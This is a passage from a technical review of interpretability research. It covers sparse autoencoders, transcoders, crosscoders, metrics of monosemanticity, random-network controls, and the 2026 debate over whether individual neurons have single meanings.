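The largest dictionary, with 34 million features, was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many alive features. A feature counts as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, so a few dead features may represent very rare concepts. Most, however, probably died because of a training problem. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They prevented most of these deaths by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining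 error. With these changes, they trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and only 7% were dead. That left roughly 15 million alive, more than in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

A large SAE with low reconstruction error can still be uninformative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a feature for every possible activation, but it would reveal nothing.

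### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model but not how the model computes them. Related methods also use an encoder, sparse features and a decoder, but change the encoder's input and what the decoder is trained to predict.

| Method | Input | What the features predict |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one place | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP | The output of that MLP |
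| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The activations at all of those layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | Activations at one layer | The activations at that layer and later ones |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The loss is the one for an SAE with a different target:

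‖MLP(**x**) − **ŷ**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

where **x** is the input to the MLP and **ŷ** is the transcoder's prediction of its output. The transcoder is therefore a wider, sparser imitation of the MLP. With SAEs before and after an MLP, someone who wants to know how one feature leads to another must still account for all the neurons in between. A transcoder replaces those neurons. The direct contribution of an early feature to a later one is then the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction, and that dot product is the same for every input.

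This sometimes lets researchers interpret a feature from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how much each token in the vocabulary would directly increase the activation of one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The top five tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames. Changing the target did not seem to make features less interpretable. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, the researchers could interpret 41 from a transcoder and 38 from an SAE.

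Crosscoders deal with features that repeat across layers. A feature that enters the residual stream early may stay there for many layers, and separate SAEs will find it again at each one. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features combine into a third over five layers. Separate SAEs would list 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would list three. A crosscoder adds up encoder readings from all the layers to get a single strength for each feature. It then decodes that strength with a different direction for each layer, since a feature's direction can change as it passes through the network.

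Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs, one for each layer of an 18-layer model. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a good deal of structure. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most features' directions changed substantially from layer to layer, even where the feature stayed strong.

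The same equations work if the "layers" come from two different models, for example a model before and after further training. Features that only one model has should then show what changed. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features are often more polysemantic than the rest and active on more inputs.

Cross-layer transcoders combine the two ideas. *Circuit Tracing* uses one to replace all of a language model's MLPs, then draws attribution graphs that show which features influenced which others on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues warn that skipping over layers this way probably gives a causal account that differs from what happens in the original model.

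### The dictionaries of 2025 and 2026

Training a full set of SAEs is expensive, so many researchers use published ones. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an early large set, has JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs and transcoders for every layer, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 262,000 features, and SAEs of about a million features at four layers of each model. It also includes crosscoders for all five models and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. Google DeepMind (2025) reports a total of over 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. To the company's knowledge in December 2025, no AI laboratory had released a larger open set of interpretability tools.

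The training recipe combines several of the fixes described above. The SAEs use JumpReLU and a Matryoshka loss, with a penalty that pushes the number of active features towards a chosen target, such as 10 or 100 per token. A second penalty eliminates features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. For a few SAEs, McDougall and colleagues added a short final stage of training that also penalises changes to the model's predictions. This partly addresses the concern that training on reconstruction alone may miss the features that matter. Many of the transcoders include a linear shortcut from input to output, so they don't need to use features for the parts of the MLP that behave linearly. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about research into new SAE designs than about using SAEs on practical problems, such as debugging strange behaviour.

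*Qwen-Scope* (2026), published in May by the team behind the Qwen models, provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features and 50 or 100 active per token. Nearly all of its SAEs have a negligible number of dead features. There are also public collections of transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set for Qwen3 with 163,840 features per layer, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), from October, uses published transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. All of these public dictionaries are far smaller than the 34-million-feature dictionary of 2024. The growth has been in how many layers and models they cover.

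As dictionaries have spread to every layer, their output has become hard to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a 400-token reply produces 20,000 feature activations from a single SAE, and many of those features only track grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt by participants in the company's fellowship programme to reduce this volume. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE to reconstruct the average. Each turn then has one short list of active features, however long the turn is.

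The turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one, both trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, had different kinds of top features in the same test conversation. A user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95 instead of 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature was related to incorrect answers in number puzzles.

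A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged both kinds of features on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Using the features alone, it picked the right turn from ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often capture specific phrases. The results, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, suggest that averaging suits a first search through long transcripts, and that ordinary features are still needed to find which words activate a feature.

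## How do researchers measure whether a feature has one meaning?

Any description of an SAE feature is a guess that researchers have to test. Bricken and colleagues tested the descriptions of a few features in detail, using two measures. *Specificity* is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and *sensitivity* is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Machine-learning researchers usually call these precision and recall. Bricken and colleagues also checked whether changing a feature altered the model's output as they would expect from the feature's supposed meaning.

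### Counting tokens

Both measures need an independent way to tell whether the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues therefore chose concepts that a simple program can recognise, such as Arabic script, Hebrew script and DNA sequences. For Arabic script, the program estimates how much more likely each token is in that script than in the training data as a whole, and this estimate serves as a proxy for the concept.

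Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature is active, so it is roughly 620 times as common there as it is overall. The feature's specificity also rises with the strength of its activation, from 25% when it is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, although three out of four of the weakest activations are on something else.

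Bricken and colleagues cared more about specificity than sensitivity, because a polysemantic neuron typically fires for clearly unrelated things, and high specificity for a rare concept rules that out. Low sensitivity may just mean that another feature fires on the examples the first one misses. For example, the Arabic feature failed to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Many Arabic characters also take up two tokens, and the main feature usually fires only on the last token, while a third feature fires on the first.

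The feature's activation and the proxy had a correlation of 0.74 over about 40 million tokens. This correlation depends on both specificity and sensitivity. If both signals were either on or off, the correlation for a rare concept would be about √(specificity × sensitivity), and 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. That estimate is rough because the actual correlation also depends on how strong the activations are.

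A low correlation can also result from an inaccurate proxy. For the DNA feature the correlation was 0.8, and in nearly all the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues examined, the feature had responded to real DNA that the program missed, for example because of a space in the sequence. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the correlation was only 0.38. They attributed most of this to the proxy, which also accepted hexadecimal numbers, while the SAE had a separate feature for those. Researchers therefore have to read the disagreements before attributing a low correlation to the feature. The method is also limited to concepts that a program can recognise. Bricken and colleagues picked these features because they were easy to test, whereas nobody can write such a simple test for text about fantasy games.

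### Ratings by people and by language models

To judge the typical feature, Bricken and colleagues had one of their team, Adam Jermyn, rate features and neurons without knowing which were which. They divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when only their strongest examples are shown. The rating reflected how confident Jermyn was in an explanation and how well it fitted both the activations and the effects on the output. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 meant "quite interpretable" and 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small, at 162 features and neurons, and Jermyn was the only rater. The neurons also came from a one-layer model, and researchers reopened the question for larger models in 2026.

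Language models can do the same job for far more features. In automated interpretation, a language model reads texts marked with a feature's activations and writes a description of the feature. A model that sees only the description then predicts the activations on new texts, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real values. Bricken and colleagues adapted this method from Bills and colleagues, who introduced it earlier in 2023. Claude made 540 predictions for each feature or neuron, and its predictions matched the real activations significantly better for features than for neurons.

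They then asked Claude to use the same descriptions to guess which tokens each unit makes more likely to come next. Half of the candidates were tokens that the unit strongly promotes and half were random, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. The descriptions were based only on the texts that activate a unit, so this result is evidence that many features have similar meanings on the input and output sides.

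Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so most later work uses yes-or-no questions, which take less. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the main options.

| Method | What the judging model does with the description |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's activation on every token |
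| Detection | Picks out the texts that contain an activating token |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses a typical version of detection. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a feature from up to 15 of the sequences that activate it most strongly. A second copy then uses the description to judge whether each of 100 sequences activates the feature. Fifty of them do, at various strengths, and the other 50 are random sequences that don't. The score is the share of sequences that the second copy judges correctly.

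A test like this does little to catch descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge, but the description reads "bridges". The judge will accept all the activating sequences and reject nearly all the others, because few random texts mention any bridge, so the wrong description scores close to 100%. A test that included near misses, such as texts about other bridges, would be harder to pass. The even split between activating and non-activating texts also makes descriptions look better than they would on ordinary text. If the judge is wrong about 10% of texts of each kind, the score is 90%. But if the feature is active in only one ordinary text in 1,000, fewer than one in a hundred of the texts the judge picks out would activate it.

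Templeton and colleagues did something similar by hand for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on misspellings in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, so it was not limited to typos. They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of code errors, though probably not all of them.

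"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature activates, by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features. The scale ran from 0, where the concept is irrelevant to the whole text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the activating text. Sensitivity, meaning whether the feature activates when the concept is present, was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. A feature may also be narrower than its description, in which case it should stay inactive on some of those texts. The paper made only a basic check of sensitivity, giving the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features each time.

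Even a good description of a feature may miss important distinctions. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests whether features distinguish between the meanings of a single word, which reconstruction error and sparsity do not measure.

### Changing the feature and watching the output

SAE training doesn't account for what later layers do with an activation, so a feature could reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. Researchers test for this with ablation and steering. To ablate the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the MLP activations and ran the rest of the model. The model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, but better at predicting some punctuation shared with other scripts. To steer the model, they gave it the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its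 highest observed value. The model then generated text that matched the feature's supposed meaning.

Steering also works in much larger models. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. With the code-error feature at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. With that feature at a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. When the researchers forced on a feature that fires on functions that add numbers, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

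These results are stronger evidence than another set of activating texts. The description of the bridge feature came only from texts that activate it, yet it also fitted what happened when the researchers forced the feature on in a conversation where it had been inactive. Researchers may also be able to use steering to distinguish features that respond to similar texts. However, the researchers set the feature to ten times its maximum, which is far outside its normal range. The experiment therefore shows what the model does when that direction dominates, but not what the feature contributes at its usual strengths.

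### Most activations are weak

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 post, bases an objection on this gap. It accepts that the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the bridge when the feature is very active, but compares naming the feature after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". From a graph by Templeton and colleagues, the post estimates that these strong activations are less than 10% of the feature's total. Claude 3 Opus had rated the bridge as irrelevant to a typical text that activates the feature.

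How much this matters depends on how the feature is used. Someone steering the model can set the feature to a high value. But a system that shuts the model down whenever the code-error feature fires will produce many false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces them but also misses real errors that activate the feature weakly.

Templeton and colleagues had themselves reported the drop in specificity at weaker activations and suggested several causes. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept, since the bridge feature also seems to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Overlapping directions may interfere with each other, the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong. The drop did not worry them much, because the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. They had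 also found that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

One reply to the post proposes weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose that 90% of a feature's activations have strength 1 and don't fit its description, while the other 10% have strength 20 and do. The feature's specificity is then 10% by count but 69% when weighted by strength. Bricken and colleagues had made a weighted plot for their Arabic feature and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text. But the same reply points out that weak activations affect the model's predictions to some extent, and that later computations may use them. Someone who understands a feature only at high strength could then misread any computation in which it is weakly active. I think this objection holds, because steering at ten times the maximum tests only the strong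 activations, whose meaning nobody disputes.

### Four numerical scores

Specificity and sensitivity measure how well one feature matches one proposed concept. To compare whole SAEs, researchers have proposed single scores for monosemanticity, but these scores use different definitions of having one meaning.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) define the Feature Monosemanticity Score in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*. It needs texts with labels, for example toxic or not toxic. In the basic version,

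score = *A* × (*L* + *G*) / 2

where *A* is the accuracy of the single best feature at predicting the label. The local term *L* is twice the drop in accuracy when that feature is removed and the next best one takes its place. The global term *G* is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from using more features. If the best feature is right 90% of the time, the next best 60%, and extra features add 4 percentage points on average, then *L* is 0.6, *G* is 0.96 and the score is 0.70.

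If the dictionary also contains a duplicate of the best feature, *L* falls to zero and the score drops to 0.43, even though that feature's meaning has not changed. The score therefore fits the stricter definition of monosemanticity, in which features and concepts correspond one to one. A feature that does no better than guessing on an evenly split task still scores 0.25 if no other feature helps. Ordinary SAEs averaged 0.27 on toxicity, Shakespearean style and private information. Härle and colleagues raised this to 0.52 by reserving some features for labelled concepts and training those features on the labels.

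Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, also use labels, but they look at the full spread of a unit's activations. For *k* concepts, let *f*ᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activations on texts about concept *i*, and let *M* be the average of these distributions. The score is

*D* = √( [*H*(*M*) − average of *H*(*f*ᵢ)] / log₂ *k* )

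where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The expression in square brackets is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the unit behaves the same way for every concept, *D* is 0, and if the distributions do not overlap at all, *D* is 1.

On a dataset with 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for the original units of Gemma 2 2B and 0.680 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. For emotions, the score rose only from 0.322 to 0.446. Fereidouni and colleagues also used a simpler measure, counting how many units were shared. About 38% of the most active original units were common to all four parts of speech tested, compared with about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features.

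A unit can have a high Jensen-Shannon score and still respond to more than one concept. A neuron that always activates at about 1 for sport and about 5 for politics would score 1, because the topic can be identified from its activation. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic, but on the usual definition it has two meanings. They also assign a score of 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. A feature so rare that it fires on only one text could therefore score 1, which may inflate the scores of large dictionaries.

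The other two scores need no labels and have mostly been used on images. The MonoSemanticity score of Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measures how similar the images that activate a unit are:

score = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different images. Here *a*ₙ is the unit's activation on image *n*, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the similarity of the two images according to a separate image model, the encoder. Take three images, two of which are alike (similarity 0.9) while the third resembles neither (0.1). If all three activate the unit fully, the score is 0.37. If the third activates it at only 0.1, the score is 0.77. Weak activations, which were the focus of the 2024 objection, therefore have little effect on the score.

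To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people a set of images for each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was close to chance, at 56.6%, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and reached 100% for the largest differences. In each tested layer of the image model CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best SAE unit scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more units than the layer.

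Part of that gap probably comes from the rescaling. An SAE unit is at its minimum, zero, on most images, so those images drop out of the sum. An ordinary neuron takes values throughout its range, so nearly every image contributes and pulls the score towards the average similarity of random images. A unit that responded equally to every image would score about that average, which depends on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average of 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3, another image model.

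Filus and Pokuciński published the Tversky Monosemanticity Score in July 2026 to avoid this dependence. They describe each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it, counting a feature as active when it exceeds its average activation in training. For two images with sets *P* and *Q*, the similarity is

(number of features in both *P* and *Q*) / (number in *P* or *Q* or both)

which is also known as the Jaccard index. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. If two images have ten active features each and share five, their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

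The two label-free scores mostly agree when DINOv3 is the encoder, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlation ranges from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński also deleted the features most relevant to an image category and measured how much accuracy a classifier lost. With CLIP as the encoder and four features deleted, the loss correlated at 0.86 with the average Tversky score and 0.65 with the embedding-based score. With DINOv3, the embedding-based score correlated slightly better with the loss.

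The Tversky score assumes that images of one concept tend to share other features. For example, pictures of wings often include beaks and feathers. A feature for the colour red might activate on images of cars, flowers and flags, which share little else, so it would score poorly despite having one meaning. The four scores can therefore rank the same features differently.

| Score | What it needs | What it rewards | A case that can mislead it |
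|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Monosemanticity | Labelled examples | One feature that predicts the label and has no substitute | Duplicate features |
| Jensen-Shannon | Labelled examples | Different activation levels for different concepts | One unit with a separate level for each of several concepts |
| MonoSemanticity | A separate image encoder | Similar-looking images | An encoder that rates most images as similar |
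| Tversky | Only the SAE's own activations | Images that share many active features | A single concept found in many settings |

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The interpretable features an SAE finds may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues checked this in 2023 by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and training an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. The researchers could not make much sense of the rest, and concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone contained.

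Heap and colleagues repeated the test on larger models, with less reassuring results. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then described 100 features from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. Among the smallest models, the trained ones scored higher than the random ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the two curves overlapped. As a control, they also ran a trained model with each token's usual vector replaced by new random numbers every time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can give low scores when activations have no stable relation to the text.

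Random networks may score well because they preserve sparse structure already in the text. If a token's vector is a sum of a few directions, *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂, then multiplying it by any matrix **W** gives *a*₁**Wd**₁ + *a*₂**Wd**₂, which is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. An SAE could recover these directions even if **W** is random. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they did not establish which effect explains their results.

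Trained and random networks did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there are more abstract. In random models it tended to stay low, because many features fired on only one or a few tokens. A wide spread does not prove that a feature is abstract, since the random-number control had one too, but the difference suggests that single-token features account for many of the good scores in random networks. A feature that fires only on "file" is monosemantic and easy to describe, but it is almost no evidence of what the network has learned.

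Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. They used three restrictions, in separate runs:

- The decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
- The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- The encoder directions stay at their random starting values.

The restricted SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones on all three tests: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

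The close matches come mainly from the second restriction, which still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that value, and the encoder trains as usual. The stricter versions did worse. With a fixed decoder, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fixed encoder, which largely determines when each feature fires, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation. In one setting, however, the fixed decoder matched full training at predicting concepts, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

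They also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it.

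These controls show that a high average score does not prove an SAE has found features the model learned. They do not show that trained SAEs find nothing, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming this. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods. The controls also weaken the evidence for individual features less than they weaken the averages. A random network could not have passed the output tests on the Arabic feature, because its predictions are meaningless however its features are changed. The restricted SAEs are harder to answer, because they are applied to a trained model and can be used to edit its answers. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction affects behaviour in the expected way, but the model may not use that direction as one of its own units.

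## Are neurons themselves closer to monosemantic than was believed?

A model certainly uses its own neurons, but it may not use the directions in an SAE's dictionary. Researchers turned away from neurons because most seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued that this had been a mistake, claiming that most neurons in current language models have one main function. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In November, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published measurements in support of Cammarata's claim.

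Goodfire has a commercial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### The car in the dog neurons

*Zoom In* gave one circuit as an example of superposition. A neuron in InceptionV1 detected cars, and in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread over a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors thought the network was storing the car feature as a pattern across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

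Such storage is only useful if a later part of the network reads it. Suppose there are five dog neurons, and a dog activates one of them at strength 1, while a car activates all five at 0.4. A later neuron could detect the car by adding up the five and subtracting 1, which gives 0 for the dog and 1 for the car. (Two dogs in one picture would also register as a car, which is a usual drawback of superposition.) Cammarata now says that nothing downstream in InceptionV1 uses the combination, and that the connections from the car neuron are ordinary generalisation and composition. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print.

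Cammarata has also reinterpreted neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had looked at the images that excited the neuron most and rejected the idea that it was responding to a shared property. The V-shape explanation is easy to test, because if it is right, the neuron should also fire for a V on a shirt collar. It also has to account for the cat legs that excite the neuron.

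The broader claim is that InceptionV1's late layers were messy because of its architecture, and that weak tools made them look worse. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same. Cammarata finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version, whereas almost none were interpretable in the original.

Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the small ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the large ones separate neurons responded to specific cars. This fits poorly with superposition, which predicts that a network short of neurons will represent unrelated things with the same neuron. In the basic experiments by Elhage and colleagues, the toy networks could not represent a broader concept instead, because their artificial features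 were independent numbers and none was a kind of another. The networks could only drop features or overlap them.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition for explaining neurons with several meanings. In this account, a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. In the main example, a language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy". It then began to also detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy".

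Each step is small, but the two ends have nothing obvious in common. Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find that it fires on a pair of letters and on a phrase about home repairs, and would probably call it polysemantic. Under the definitions in *Zoom In*, the neuron is multifaceted if these cases are related, and its training history makes them look related.

This account is weak because a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. For neuron 4e:55, the chain could run from car to road, village, farm and cat. A chain that a researcher thinks up afterwards is therefore poor evidence. A training record is better, because the meanings have to appear in the order the chain predicts. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training and reports that in every case they grew into neighbouring concepts, including the least legible neurons in a retrained copy of the original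 InceptionV1.

Even if every such chain is real, the trained neuron still fires on every link in it. A monitor that used the "diy" neuron to find texts about home repairs would raise false alarms on other words containing "iy". Knowing how the neuron developed makes these errors easier to predict but doesn't make the neuron more specific.

### What the 90% counts

In Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares add up to about 100%, so any poles with two clearly unrelated functions must be among those not yet understood, or hidden by how the audits group meanings.

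A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A ReLU neuron has only one, because its output is never negative. Most recent language models instead use gated neurons, which take two readings of their input, *g* (the gate) and *u*, and multiply them:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + *e*⁻ᵍ)

SiLU(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive. When *g* is negative, SiLU(*g*) is a small negative number, never below about −0.28. The signs of the two readings therefore give four cases.

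| Gate *g* | Other reading *u* | Activation | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | Positive |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | Negative |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 | Negative |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 | Positive |

A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Later layers can respond differently to the two, so it is reasonable to describe them separately, but scoring them separately makes neurons look more monosemantic than they are. A neuron that fires positively for one concept and negatively for an unrelated one has two meanings, but the audit would score it as two clean poles. If 10% of poles lack one main function and the two poles of a neuron are independent, 81% of neurons have one main function at each pole, and in some of those the two functions differ. Each pole also combines two of the four cases, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*,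 point out that the four sometimes have quite different functions.

The 90% figure also depends on how many of the weaker activations a researcher includes. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In Cammarata's experience, weak activations mostly add related meanings like these. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from relatively small samples that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

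There are also two ways to define "strong". Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and it exceeds 5 on one token in 10,000 and lies between 0.5 and 5 on another 3% of tokens. A cutoff at half the maximum keeps only the activations above 5. A cutoff at the top 3% of tokens keeps about 300 per 10,000, nearly all of them between 0.5 and 5. The neuron could seem to respond to one thing under the first cutoff and to several under the second. Cammarata prefers to rely on each neuron's own range rather than a common standard, which makes sense for studying one neuron but leaves more room for judgement when averaging over many.

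The last choice is what counts as one concept, which again raises the problem of broad and narrow concepts. For instance, an auditor has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept or two. Auditing tools can also make a neuron seem less monosemantic than it is. Some apparently unrelated activations of the Titanic neuron came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata says that readers shouldn't rely heavily on any single score, and included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

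### Sparse, describable and predictable

Tigges and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of these neurons' activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, which typically means about 6% less probability on the correct token.

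This experiment measures how much weak activations matter for predicting ordinary text. It answers part of an old objection, since the meaning of weak activations matters less if the model barely needs them. But the experiment removes the smallest contributions first and leaves intact a "shared" expert that processes every token. An average over ordinary text can also hide large effects on rare inputs. Most importantly, a sparse neuron can still have several meanings. A neuron that fires for Korean text and for academic citations, each on 1% of tokens, is inactive at least 98% of the time. Superposition only works when features are sparse, so we should expect neurons to be inactive most of the time whether or not they are monosemantic.

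To study what a neuron means, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons make it fire and how later ones use its output. They then grouped firings that play the same role into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers deliberately gave role priority over similarity between the activating texts, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions, which is weaker than claiming that each neuron has one meaning.

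AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. From a description alone, a judging model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so an overly broad description would still do well, as in the detection tests for SAE features. The test also does not penalise multiple meanings, so "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" would count as an excellent description of neuron 4e:55.

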